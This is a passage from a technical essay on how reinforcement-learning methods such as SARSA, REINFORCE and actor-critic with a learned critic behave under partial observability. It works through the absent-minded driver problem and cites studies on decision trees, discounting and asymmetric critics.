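Suppose the first exit now pays 1, the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. The driver should obviously always continue. His plan is worth

U(p) = (1 − p) + 2p²,

which is 2 at p = 1 and only 1 at p = 0. But if he always exits, he is certainly at the first junction whenever he has a choice. Continuing once would take him to the second junction, where his policy would make him exit for nothing. A causal thirder who expects to exit therefore prefers to exit.

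For a general p, the averages of complete returns are 1/(1 + p) for exiting and 4p/(1 + p) for continuing, so exiting looks better whenever p is below 1/4. An ε-greedy driver who starts out favouring exits and explores 10% of the time records about 0.91 for exiting and 0.36 for continuing. These estimates are accurate, so he keeps favouring exits however long he learns. To find the better policy, he would have to continue more than a quarter of the time.

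The two entries also tie at p = 1/4, which makes that policy ratifiable too, even though its value of 0.875 is the lowest for any p. The best policy, an inferior deterministic policy and the worst policy are therefore all ratifiable. A learner is unlikely to stay at the worst one, because a small change in p in either direction makes the action that is now more probable look better.

Bootstrapping helps SARSA here. SARSA values the next junction partly as if it were another first junction, where exiting would yield 1. This error reduced its payoff on the original highway, but here it moves SARSA towards the better plan, because it makes the entry for "continue" exceed the entry for "exit" at every p above 0. At p = 0.1, the entries are 1.02 for continuing and 0.91 for exiting.

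Bell and colleagues' coordination game has the same structure, with an opponent's choice in place of the driver's choice at the other junction. The agent and the opponent each choose a or b, and the opponent draws from the agent's own policy. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the agent chooses a with probability x, a is worth 2x and b is worth 1 − x. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. The mixture earns 2/3 on average, less than any other policy. When a learner mostly chooses b, its occasional tries of a nearly always meet b and earn nothing.

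Both traps depend on the learner testing an action at one occurrence of an observation while following its usual policy everywhere else. Perkins gives an algorithm that instead tests the action at every occurrence of the observation in an episode, and proves that if the algorithm converges, changing the action at any single observation would not improve the policy. On the 1-0-2 highway it would compare 1 for exiting with 2 for continuing. In a small maze where the agent sensed only whether the squares to its left and right were open, all 100 runs had settled on the same memoryless policy by episode 4,551. When Perkins gave the agent one bit of memory, some runs were still switching between neighbouring policies of nearly equal value after 10 million episodes. The algorithm considers only deterministic policies, so on the original highway it could do no better than always continuing.

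### An experiment with decision trees

A large experimental test comes from *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026). Kohler and colleagues wanted agents whose policies people could read as *decision trees*. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "is x at most 1?", determine the action. The usual method trains a neural network and then fits a tree that imitates it. Kohler and colleagues examined a method by Topin and colleagues (2021) that learns the tree directly from rewards.

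In this method, asking a question is an action. The agent starts out knowing only the widest possible bounds on each feature of the state. A question narrows the bounds and earns a reward ζ, which the designer sets to encourage or discourage questions. A move in the underlying task resets the bounds. The policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current bounds to yield a readable tree. An agent that could see the full state would have no need to ask questions. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes the task equivalent to finding a deterministic memoryless policy for a partially observable problem. After every move, the agent returns to the same uninformative observation, whatever state it is in.

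Kohler and colleagues used a grid of four squares with a goal in one corner. The best tree has a single test, whether the agent is in the left column, and moves the agent right if it is and down if it isn't. They created 100 versions of the task, with ζ between 0 and 1, for which this tree is the best deterministic policy. They trained each algorithm 100 times on each version, for a total of 10,000 runs per algorithm. The algorithms were Q-learning, SARSA and a policy-gradient method whose final policy they made deterministic, together with an *asymmetric* version of each.

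Asymmetric Q-learning keeps a second table for the true states, which it can use only during training, and takes its targets from that table. On the highway, it would value continuing from the first junction by looking up the value of the second junction, instead of a value for junctions in general. It therefore avoids SARSA's mistake of averaging the junctions twice, although its entries still depend on how often the policy visits each junction.

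None of the six algorithms found the best tree often. The most common result was a tree with no questions, which makes the same move everywhere. Even the best such tree never reaches the goal from two of the four squares. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning produced a tree with no questions in almost all of its 100 runs. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and SARSA found the best tree more often than the ordinary versions. The algorithms consistently found the best policy when Kohler and colleagues chose values of ζ that made it trivial (either never asking or only asking).

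To check whether poor settings were to blame, they fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings, including eligibility traces, optimistic initial entries and decaying exploration. They ran each combination ten times for a million steps, with 768 combinations for asymmetric SARSA alone. Q-learning found the best tree 3% of the time. When it could observe the full state, it found an optimal policy 50% of the time, both in the original grid and in the version with questions. The 50% shows that many of the settings were bad for any problem, but both cases used the same kinds of settings, and hiding the state cut the success rate from 50% to 3%.

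As a control, Kohler and colleagues replaced the grid with a classification task. The agent had to label one of four data points, and the next point was then drawn uniformly at random. The bounds still hid the exact point, but nothing the agent had done before the last reset could affect which point it now faced. The current bounds therefore contained everything relevant from the past, so the problem became an ordinary, fully observable one. The algorithms now consistently found the best tree across 200 values of ζ. The grid had been hard because its hidden state persisted from one move to the next, as the driver's position does.

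The counts of final trees don't show how each run failed. Runs often converged to repeating a single move, which looks more like the trap on the 1-0-2 highway than like endless switching, since asking a question is useful only if the agent also learns to act differently on the answers. The asymmetric versions partly succeeded, which suggests that bootstrapping errors were only part of the problem. Kohler and colleagues consider further attempts to overcome the partial observability a poor research direction, and instead recommend imitation or policy-gradient training of trees whose structure the designer fixes in advance.

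## Do policy-gradient methods optimise the plan made in advance?

After each trip, a policy-gradient driver directly adjusts p, his probability of continuing. Unlike a value-based driver, he can stay at p = 2/3 without two estimates being equal, and a small change in his data changes his behaviour only slightly. If he learns from complete returns, his adjustments on average follow the slope of the plan's expected payoff.

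### Estimating the slope from whole trips

The probability of any particular episode is a product. Some factors belong to the environment, such as the probability of the next state. The others are the probabilities π(a|o) with which the policy takes each action a at each observation o, and only these depend on the policy's parameters. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Therefore

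slope of expected payoff = average over episodes of [total reward × Σ ∇ log π(a|o)],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters and the sum runs over all the actions in the episode. The term ∇ log π(a|o) is the *score* of an action, the direction in which the parameters must move to make it more probable. The environment's probabilities have dropped out, and the hidden states with them. The learner needs only its own observations, actions and rewards, so it never has to judge how likely it was to be in one state rather than another.

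Because an action cannot affect earlier rewards, the learner can multiply each score by the return from that action onwards, instead of the total reward, and get the same average. Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version, in which rewards and observations may depend on the entire history and the agent acts on any finite summary of it. A memoryless policy is the special case where the summary is the current observation. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver had already trained such policies on partially observable problems in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), using a gradient estimate that requires no knowledge of the underlying state.

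For the driver, the score of continuing is 1/p and the score of exiting is −1/(1 − p). There are three possible trips:

| Trip | Probability | Payoff | Sum of scores | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first junction | 1 − p | 0 | −1/(1 − p) | 0 |
| Continues, then exits | p(1 − p) | 4 | 1/p − 1/(1 − p) | 4 − 8p |
| Continues twice | p² | 1 | 2/p | 2p |

The last column adds up to 4 − 6p, the slope of U(p) = 4p − 3p². The slope is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it, so with small enough steps the driver approaches the best plan from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. To get this result, he must count both continuations on a trip that ends at the motel. If he scored only the first use of each action, his average update would be 4 − 7p, and he would stop at p = 4/7.

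A single trip gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. At the best plan, a trip that ends at the second exit pushes p down with a strength of 6, and a trip that ends at the motel pushes it up with a strength of 3. Trips end at the motel twice as often, so the pushes cancel on average, but p keeps moving unless the steps shrink. Kar and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average squared length of the gradient over K episodes falls roughly as 1/√K. This guarantees that the learner comes close to policies where the gradient is nearly zero, but not that those policies are good.

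### One update, several reasoners

The slope can also be written as a sum over hidden states:

slope = Σ N(s) Σ ∇π(a|o) Q(s, a),

where N(s) is the visit frequency of state s and the inner sum runs over the actions. Raising the probability of one action lowers the probabilities of others by the same total, so only differences in value matter. One can therefore replace Q(s, a) by the *causal advantage*, the amount by which taking action a once in state s beats following the policy there.

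On the highway, this sum is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the expected number of junctions, 1 + p, times the gap between the averaging learner's two entries. Each expected update therefore moves the policy in the direction a causal thirder recommends.

The update can also be described as evidential. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) point out that slightly raising an action's probability makes it slightly more likely at every indistinguishable moment, much as an evidential reasoner assumes. They describe the gradient as capturing the effect of a "local" evidential change. The evidential double halfer ranks policies for one observation exactly as the planner does, so for small changes she agrees with both the planner and the causal thirder. One therefore cannot tell from a policy-gradient update which credence the learner has. Unlike the averaging learner, the driver also keeps no estimates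 that one could check for the thirder's weights.

The descriptions give the same direction for each step and the same stopping point, but they suggest different accounts of what the learner is maximising. The learner steadily increases the plan's payoff. Raising p from 0.53 to 2/3 improves that payoff but lowers the average return per visit, which is what a thirder at a junction expects to get. The thirder approves of every small step by his credence at the time, but his credence changes along the way.

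Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this connection in a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015). He had first thought that the decision theories would all agree in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy affects the outcome only through the agent's actions. He then suggested an exception for forgetful agents, whose beliefs about their present state depend on their own policy because they have no record of their past. As far as he knew, people used only direct policy search in that setting, and he judged it "the same as UDT (not CDT)" when episodes are independent, meaning that it matches updateless rather than causal decision theory.

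Christiano is right about what such a search maximises, but the contrast with CDT needs qualifying when the search follows a gradient, because it then stops at policies that a causal thirder would ratify. Only a search that compares whole policies and finds the best one fully satisfies UDT. The independence of episodes matters because REINFORCE credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. It therefore misses any effect the action has on later episodes, for example through a predictor who has watched earlier ones.

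### Where the ascent can stop

The expected payoff of a memoryless policy is a polynomial in its action probabilities, and its degree is at most the largest number of decisions in an episode. Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any such polynomial into a decision problem with imperfect recall. To represent 2x²y − 3xyz, for example, chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the agent faces observation x twice and observation y once, and gets 4 if it chooses "left" all three times. If it picks the second, the agent faces x, y and z once each, and gets −6 if it chooses "left" all three times. Every other outcome has a payoff of 0. The expected payoff is then the original polynomial, where x, y and z are the probabilities of choosing "left" at the corresponding observations.

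Finding the best memoryless policy is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given payoff, even if there is only one observation and the agent makes at most two decisions per episode. The highway also has this form, but it is easy to solve because it has only two actions, and the difficulty comes from having many. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can even get arbitrarily close to the best payoff in all such problems.

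Gradient ascent searches for something easier to find, a policy that meets the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions and that a causal thirder would therefore ratify. The number of steps needed to satisfy these conditions to within an error ε grows only polynomially in 1/ε. But each extra decimal place of precision makes ε ten times smaller, so very high precision still takes many steps. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the high-precision problem is at least as hard as any in CLS, a class of continuous local search problems with no known efficient general method. The high-precision problem also belongs to CLS if one can easily compute a lower bound on how often the agent reaches any observation that it reaches at all.

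Policies that an evidential double halfer would ratify are harder to find, because they must not be improved by any change at an observation, large or small. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this difficulty is a reason to prefer the causal thirder's standard for some purposes, and leave the question open. It is a reason to expect trained agents to meet the causal thirder's standard, since gradient training searches for policies that do. This doesn't settle whether an agent *ought* to be satisfied with such a policy.

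Gradient ascent can stop at a policy that is far from the best. On the highway where the exits pay 1 and 0 and driving past both pays 2, a driver whose probability p of driving on starts below 1/4 ends up always exiting. A point with zero slope may not even be a local maximum. In Tewolde and colleagues' problem where the sequence L, R, X pays 5, the slope is zero at the policy C and X, but an agent that shifted a small probability ε from C equally to L and R would earn 5ε²/4 instead of nothing. A learner that already tries L and R occasionally will move away from C, but slowly, because the slope shrinks with ε.

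Whether a learner gets trapped can depend on where it starts. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which the agent chooses one probability x and its expected payoff is (xᵏ − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.1, the payoff is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1. It falls with x until xᵏ = 0.1 and rises after that. If k is 20, the low point is at x ≈ 0.89, so following the slope upward leads to the worse end, x = 0, from about 89% of evenly spread starting points. A smaller ε and a large enough k can make the result arbitrarily bad, relative to the best and worst payoffs, from almost every starting point.

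### How first-order methods do on larger problems

To learn what usually happens, rather than what can happen in such constructions, Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 decision problems with up to 23 million nodes in their decision trees. Some modelled safety tests in simulation, others modelled a search for suitable candidates under privacy rules, and the rest were random. They compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum if it finishes, with several first-order methods, which use only slopes. *Projected gradient descent*, used here to climb rather than descend, steps along the slope and then returns to the nearest valid set of probabilities. AMSGrad also adapts its step sizes to past slopes.

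*Regret matching* is a method from game theory that has helped to solve poker. For each action at each observation, it keeps a running total of how much better the action looked than the current mixture, and it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The variant RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero. It needs no step size, and its policy can change abruptly. For example, a driver who starts at p = 1/2 and uses RM⁺ moves to p = 1, then to 0.2, then to 0.66.

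The first-order methods ran from 12 random starting policies on each problem, and the comparison uses the median run. Most problems had a time limit of four hours.

| Method | Problems on which it converged (of 61) | Problems on which no method found a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Projected gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| RM⁺ | 55 | 43 |

Gurobi did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, it took over four minutes to find the optimal value of 10.38. Projected gradient descent found the same value in 0.7 seconds and RM⁺ in one second. With 540,000 nodes, both first-order methods reached 8.54 in under a minute, while Gurobi had reached only 6.41 when its time ran out.

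In the main comparison, the first-order methods reached the optimum on all six problems that Gurobi solved, which surprised Tewolde and colleagues. They did less well on the random problems. On one with 42,000 nodes, projected gradient descent got 0.55 and RM⁺ got 0.65, while Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 without finishing. Regret matching is not always better than gradient ascent. If the payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², regret matching's large first step takes it to x = 0 or x = 1, the two worst policies, and it stays there. Gradient ascent with small steps finds the maximum at x = 1/2 if it starts close enough.

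All the first-order methods in the benchmark were given the whole decision tree and computed exact gradients. One pass down the tree gave the probability of reaching each node, and one pass up gave the value of each action there. These are the two factors in the causal thirder's calculation. The first-order methods all reached the same value in the simulation problems, which suggests that bad stopping points are uncommon there. Because the gradients were exact, the results do not show how well REINFORCE would perform with the noise of sampled episodes. Most practical systems reduce that noise with a learned critic, which can reintroduce bootstrapping errors.

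### Discounting returns but not visits

Designers also reduce noise by discounting. Effects on distant rewards are hard to estimate, so the learner multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. If the goal is to maximise the discounted payoff from the start of the episode, the gradient contains a second discount, which multiplies the contribution of an action at step t by γᵗ because the rewards that follow the action are at least t steps from the start. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examines eight popular algorithms, including PPO and A3C, and finds that all of them omit this second discount. Only one of the eight original papers acknowledges the omission.

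Leaving it out changes the weights on hidden states. For the driver, the discounted payoff is γ(4p − 3p²), because every trip that pays anything involves two decisions. The correct slope is γ(4 − 6p), and the best plan is still p = 2/3. In that slope, the second junction has a weight of γp. Without the outer discount it has a weight of p, as in ordinary thirding, although the value of continuing at the first junction is still discounted. The expected update becomes

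γ(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4γ − 3p(1 + γ),

which is zero at p = 4γ/(3 + 3γ).

| Discount factor γ | Rest point | Undiscounted payoff of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 0.99 | 0.663 | 1.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.632 | 1.330 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 1.185 |
| 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.441 |

The driver exits too often because the loss from missing the second exit counts in full, while the gain from reaching it is discounted. For γ below 1, his rest point maximises neither the discounted nor the undiscounted payoff. With the discount factors designers usually choose, the payoff lost on so short a trip is negligible.

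With more than one parameter, the update may not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with a two-step problem that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent makes the right choice at both steps. The probabilities of the right choices are q₁ and q₂, and each is set separately. Apart from factors that come from the parameterisation, the update is γq₂ for q₁ and q₁ for q₂. If these were the components of a gradient, the first would have to change with q₂ at the same rate as the second changes with q₁. The rates are γ and 1, so no such function exists unless γ = 1. Omitting the discount factor from the second component does no harm in this example, since both updates still make the right choices more likely.

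It does harm in another of their examples, where the agent must use the same action probabilities in every state. At the first state, action a₁ gains 1 and a₂ loses 1. At the second, a₁ loses 2 and then leads to a gain of 100, while a₂ gains 2 and then leads to a loss of 100. With γ = 0, the correct gradient counts only the first state and favours a₁. The usual update counts the immediate rewards at both states, and a₂'s advantage at the second is twice a₁'s advantage at the first. The agent therefore learns always to choose a₂ and gets a total of −99 instead of +99. Here, any γ above 0.01 would reverse the direction of the update, but Nota and Thomas say that one can build similar examples with long horizons for γ = 0.99 or higher. They add that states reliably share a policy in this way under partial observability.

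It also doesn't help if the influence of the environment's past states fades quickly. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* describes an agent whose state is its last action, starting from state 0.

The policy chooses action 1 with the same probability p in both states. Action 1 gives a reward of 1/4 if the last action was 1 and −3/4 if it was 0, while action 0 always gives 0. With γ = 1/2, the usual update is zero at p = 1/2, although lowering p would increase the discounted return. Starting from p = 0.6, the usual update leads to always choosing action 1, for a discounted return of −0.5, while the correct gradient leads to never choosing it, for a return of 0. The past affects only the next step here, so fast mixing alone does not remove the mismatch, as that 2026 analysis concludes.

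The wrong weights can lead to a worse policy when states share parameters. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the usual update still reaches the best policy if every state has its own parameters and can occur at the start of an episode. The weights then affect only how fast the agent learns in each state. When two states share parameters but require different actions, as the driver's junctions do, the weights also determine the compromise between those actions.

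The error shrinks as γ approaches 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the gap between the usual update and the undiscounted gradient is at most proportional to 1 − γ. For the driver, the gap is exactly (1 − γ)(4 − 3p). A designer could instead restore the missing factor, but then later steps in an episode would count for exponentially less. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2022) in which PPO performed better on some tasks without the factor than with it.

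## What does a learned critic do to policy-gradient training?

REINFORCE learns slowly because the return after an action depends on much else besides that action. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) explains that the estimated gradient gets noisier as episodes get longer, since the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later ones. Most practical policy-gradient methods therefore also train a critic, which estimates the expected return from the current observation. In these *actor-critic* methods, the policy is the actor, and the critic's estimates help determine how much each action's probability rises or falls.

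A learned critic reduces noise in the gradient estimate but can introduce bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem, because more data will average out noise, but bias can lead the learner to a poor policy that isn't even a local optimum, however much data it has. With aliased observations, this can happen even when the critic has learned everything its inputs allow.

### Baselines and bootstrapping

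Let v be the critic's estimate for a junction. The driver can use it as a *baseline*. He still waits for the trip to end, but he multiplies each action's score by the return minus v, so an action becomes more probable if the trip went better than expected. He exits with probability 1 − p and score −1/(1 − p), and continues with probability p and score 1/p, so subtracting v adds v to the expected update through exiting and removes v through continuing. These changes cancel, so the expected update is still 4 − 6p, the slope of the plan's payoff. This holds even if v is badly wrong, as long as v doesn't depend on the action being scored.

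The driver can also use the critic for bootstrapping, by multiplying the score by the *one-step error*, which is the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next observation, minus its estimate for the current one. Schulman and colleagues show that this gives the right gradient if the critic's estimates are the true values, and generally a biased one otherwise. The driver's critic cannot meet this condition, because it gives both junctions the same estimate although their values differ.

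### The driver with a one-step critic

Four things can happen at a junction:

| Event | Expected times per trip | One-step error | Score | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first junction | 1 − p | −v | −1/(1 − p) | v |
| Continues at the first | p | v − v = 0 | 1/p | 0 |
| Exits at the second | p(1 − p) | 4 − v | −1/(1 − p) | −p(4 − v) |
| Continues at the second | p² | 1 − v | 1/p | p(1 − v) |

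The last column adds up to v − 3p. A critic that also learns from one-step errors settles where they average zero, which is at v = 4p − 3p². That is exactly what the plan is worth, yet the expected update is

4p − 3p² − 3p = p(1 − 3p),

which vanishes at p = 1/3, the rest point of one-step SARSA. The second row is responsible. Continuing at the first junction is the only way to get home, but it takes the driver to a junction that looks the same and has the same estimate, so he gets no credit for it.

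Dividing p(1 − 3p) by the expected number of junctions, 1 + p, gives the gap between SARSA's two entries, just as dividing 4 − 6p by 1 + p gave the gap for the averaging learner. With a one-step critic, policy-gradient training therefore compares the two actions as SARSA does instead of as the causal thirder does.

The actor-critic driver can also settle at this policy, because his expected update is positive below p = 1/3 and negative above it. An ε-greedy SARSA driver would keep switching. If the actor-critic driver starts with the best plan, p = 2/3, he drifts away from it and his average payoff falls from 1.33 to 1. As with SARSA, the same bias helps on the highway where the exits pay 1 and 0 and driving past both pays 2. The expected update there is p(1 + 2p), which leads to the best plan from any p above 0. The true gradient leads to always exiting from any p below 1/4.

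On such a short trip, bootstrapping doesn't even reduce the noise. At p = 2/3, the variance of the update from a single trip is 12 with plain returns, 9.3 with v as a baseline and 19.2 with bootstrapped one-step errors. Bootstrapping is useful in long episodes, where a complete return contains the noise of hundreds of later steps.

### Between the two in practice

Most current methods use the critic in both ways. In *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analyse, the learner multiplies the one-step error k steps after the action by (γλ)ᵏ and adds up the results, starting with the error at the action itself. At λ = 0, only that first error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the complete return minus a baseline, so an inaccurate critic adds no bias. Between these values, lowering λ reduces noise but makes the update depend more on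 the critic.

If the driver's critic learns with the same λ as his policy, training has the same rest points as SARSA(λ) with accumulating traces. At λ = 0.95, he continues with probability 0.663, and his expected payoff is almost as high as under the best plan.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that value of λ, 0.95, as a common practical choice. This value is often used with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) calls PPO a default baseline for training large language models. PPO limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. The limit has no first-order effect near the current policy, so it does not correct a biased update direction.

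Whether λ = 0.95 is high enough depends on how long the hidden difference takes to affect the rewards. On the highway it takes one step. Even without discounting, the weight on later errors falls below one half after 14 steps and below one hundredth after 90. PPO also commonly collects experience in segments much shorter than an episode and uses the critic's estimate at the end of each segment, so even λ = 1 leaves some bootstrapping unless the segment reaches the end of the episode.

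The bias arises only if the critic's input leaves out something about the past that matters for the future. A language model whose context contains the whole episode is not in the driver's position, but it could be if the system dropped earlier text.

### A control problem with an exact answer

In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) works out how large the bias can be in a continuous control problem. The agent tries to keep a quantity v near zero. It observes v every 0.05 time units and applies a correction u, while a hidden, slowly varying force z also pushes v. The penalty per unit of time is v² + u². The agent has no memory and corrects in proportion to its current observation, u = −kv, plus random noise for exploration. It learns only the *gain* k, which sets how strongly it reacts.

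The ideal controller, which estimates the hidden force from past observations, has a cost of 0.1989, the lowest of any policy. The best memoryless policy has a gain of 1.649 and a cost of 0.2196, only 10.4% higher. The expected update of a one-step actor-critic learner, however, is zero at a gain of 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964, or 35% above that of the best memoryless policy. Most of the learner's extra cost over the ideal controller therefore comes from how it learns rather than from its lack of memory.

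The critic fits a quadratic function of v, including constant and linear terms. This form is suitable because the true value functions in this problem are quadratic. Once the system reaches its long-run behaviour, however, the hidden force on average restores all the motion that the control removes. The observed v then moves almost like a random walk, and a large value tends to be followed by another large value. A bootstrapping critic whose only input is v treats this persistence as a property of v itself. It predicts high costs for a long time after a large v, so its cost curve is far too steep. At the best memoryless policy, its curvature is 16.7 instead of 1.11. The actor therefore overestimates the benefit of pushing v back towards zero and raises the gain.

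It stops only when the cost of ever larger corrections balances the inflated curvature. This rest point, where the update vanishes, exists only because the agent acts at discrete intervals rather than in continuous time. When the intervals are short, halving them roughly doubles the gain at the rest point. At such high gains, the agent cancels the hidden force almost exactly, and its cost is close to the force's mean square (0.3 here). Gözel proves that this cost does not depend on the distribution of the force, but the gain at the rest point does. Across five kinds of disturbance with the same correlations over time, that gain ranged from 8.75 to 29.88.

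To check whether actual training follows the expected update, Gözel started six runs at the best memoryless gain. All six moved away from it in the predicted direction, reaching a gain of about 4.82 after 1.2 million steps. By then they had covered only about a seventh of the distance to the rest point at 24.79, and they were moving about 20% more slowly than the averaged equations predict. Gözel does not prove that the runs would converge to the rest point.

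### Looking further ahead and remembering more

Raising λ moves the rest point back towards the best memoryless policy, but most of the improvement comes in a narrow range. At λ = 0.9 the cost at the rest point is still 33% too high, and it is barely lower at 0.95. The excess falls to 23% at 0.984, 1.5% at 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.999. The driver needed much less lookahead because his two junctions are only one step apart, whereas the hidden force in Gözel's problem persists for about 20 steps. Across nine combinations of persistence and sampling interval, the excess halved once the learner looked ahead roughly two to three times as long as the force persisted. No value of λ is therefore safe in every environment. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess is 29.6% in the standard problem but only 3.9% if the hidden force fades twice as fast.

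Gözel then trained neural networks on the same problem with PPO. Some networks saw only the current v, while others saw the last 32 values of v, which contain enough information to estimate the hidden force. Each configuration had five runs of 10 million steps.

| λ | Cost at the predicted rest point | Median cost, current value only | Median cost, last 32 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
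| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Looking further ahead brought both kinds of agent close to the best memoryless cost of 0.2196. Adding the past values made little difference at either λ. No run did better than the best memoryless policy, although an agent that used its 32 values well could have, so the networks apparently did not learn to use the information they had. These results may not hold for other implementations. An earlier version of the program, trained for 4 million steps, reached the best memoryless policy at λ = 0.9 when it had past values, and Gözel has not found out why the results differ. The experiments did not include recurrent networks.

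Gözel suspected that the agents with past values failed at λ = 0.9 because their exploration noise died out during training, and recorded a prediction that fixed noise would prevent the failure. But with fixed noise, none of five runs kept the good policy at λ = 0.9, while four of five did at λ = 0.99 with the same noise. The theory does not fully explain these runs. In three of the five failures, the gain rose, became unstable and then fell to nearly zero, and the final costs were above those at the predicted rest point. All the deep-learning evidence also comes from one family of problems and one algorithm.

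### Treasure, tiger and a dark room

Bootstrapping can mislead the learner even if the current observation is all that a perfect policy needs. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives an example with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a treasure and the right door to a room with a tiger. An agent in front of a door can see whether it is the left or the right one, and can enter or move to the other door. Once inside a room, the agent stays there forever, and it receives a reward of 1 at every step in the treasure room. Both rooms are dark, so they give the same observation.

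The best policy is to enter on the left and change doors on the right. Suppose instead that the agent always enters, is equally likely to start in any of the four places, and discounts by γ = 0.9. The left door is then worth 9 and the right door 0. A one-step critic values both doors at 4.5, because both lead to "dark", which is worth 5 on average. Singh and colleagues' 1994 example has the same structure.

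This error also prevents the agent from improving. Entering either door appears to be worth 0.9 times the value of "dark". Changing doors only delays entry by a step, so it appears to be worth at most 0.81 times that value. This is true under any policy, so one-step updates always favour entering, even at the tiger's door, where entering is worth nothing and going to the treasure instead would be worth 8.1.

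Lambrechts and colleagues turn this into a general bound on the critic's error. For a critic that sees only what the agent sees or remembers, the bound has four parts. Three come from limited training, the critic's restricted form, and a mismatch between the situations it learns from and those it bootstraps from. The fourth measures aliasing by comparing the probabilities of the hidden states given the agent's whole history with their probabilities given only what the agent retains. After the agent enters the left door, its history gives the treasure room probability 1, while "dark" alone gives it 1/2. The fourth part includes only the steps where the critic bootstraps, so a longer lookahead makes it smaller.

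### A critic that sees the hidden state

If the critic also receives the true state, the aliasing part of the bound disappears. Like the asymmetric versions of Q-learning and SARSA, this method needs the true state only during training, when a simulator can often supply it.

In the driver problem, the critic now has two estimates, 4p − 3p² for the first junction and 4 − 3p for the second. Continuing at the first junction earns the difference between them instead of zero, so the expected one-step update is again 4 − 6p, which agrees with a causal thirder. In Gözel's problem, a critic with access to the hidden force also returns the rest point to the best memoryless gain.

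Lambrechts and colleagues' result concerns upper bounds for critics and policies of a simple form, so it doesn't prove that a full-state critic always leads to a better policy. Such a critic may even increase another term in their bound. At p = 2/3, continuing is worth 2 more than exiting at the first junction and 3 less at the second, and a policy that must treat both junctions alike cannot fit both differences.

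The state alone is enough for the driver's critic because it determines what he sees and therefore how he will act. An agent with memory may act differently in the same state, depending on its history. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that for such an agent, a critic given only the state generally has no fixed quantity to estimate, and that its estimates can be biased even when that quantity exists. A critic given both the state and the agent's history avoids both problems, because the history determines how the agent will act and the state determines how the environment will respond.

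They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each method and setting. In two of the tasks, the agent has to choose between a path to heaven and a path to hell, and can find out which is which by first visiting a priest. A critic given only the state assigns the same value at the fork whether or not the agent has visited the priest, so it gives no credit for the visit. Only agents whose critic received both state and history learned to solve these two tasks. With a state-only critic, agents did well on one of the eight tasks and failed, learned inferior policies or became unstable on the rest.

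*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) proves that the state and the policy's own memory are enough for the critic, without the whole history, because the policy's future actions depend on the past only through that memory. The memory alone would not be enough, since two pasts that leave the same memory can lead to different hidden states. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst et al., 2025) shows that any extra signal that depends on the state gives unbiased gradient estimates, and that well-chosen partial signals can match or outperform the full state.

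Louette and colleagues tested their critic on a simulated drone that uses a camera to chase another, with PPO, λ = 0.95 and 20 runs per version. In an open arena, a critic given only the state did about as well as theirs. When a wall could hide the other drone, the pursuer's memory of where it had gone mattered more, and their critic had a slight advantage. A biased critic can therefore be adequate if the missing information has little effect on what the agent does next.

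## What do these algorithms do when they face copies or predictors?

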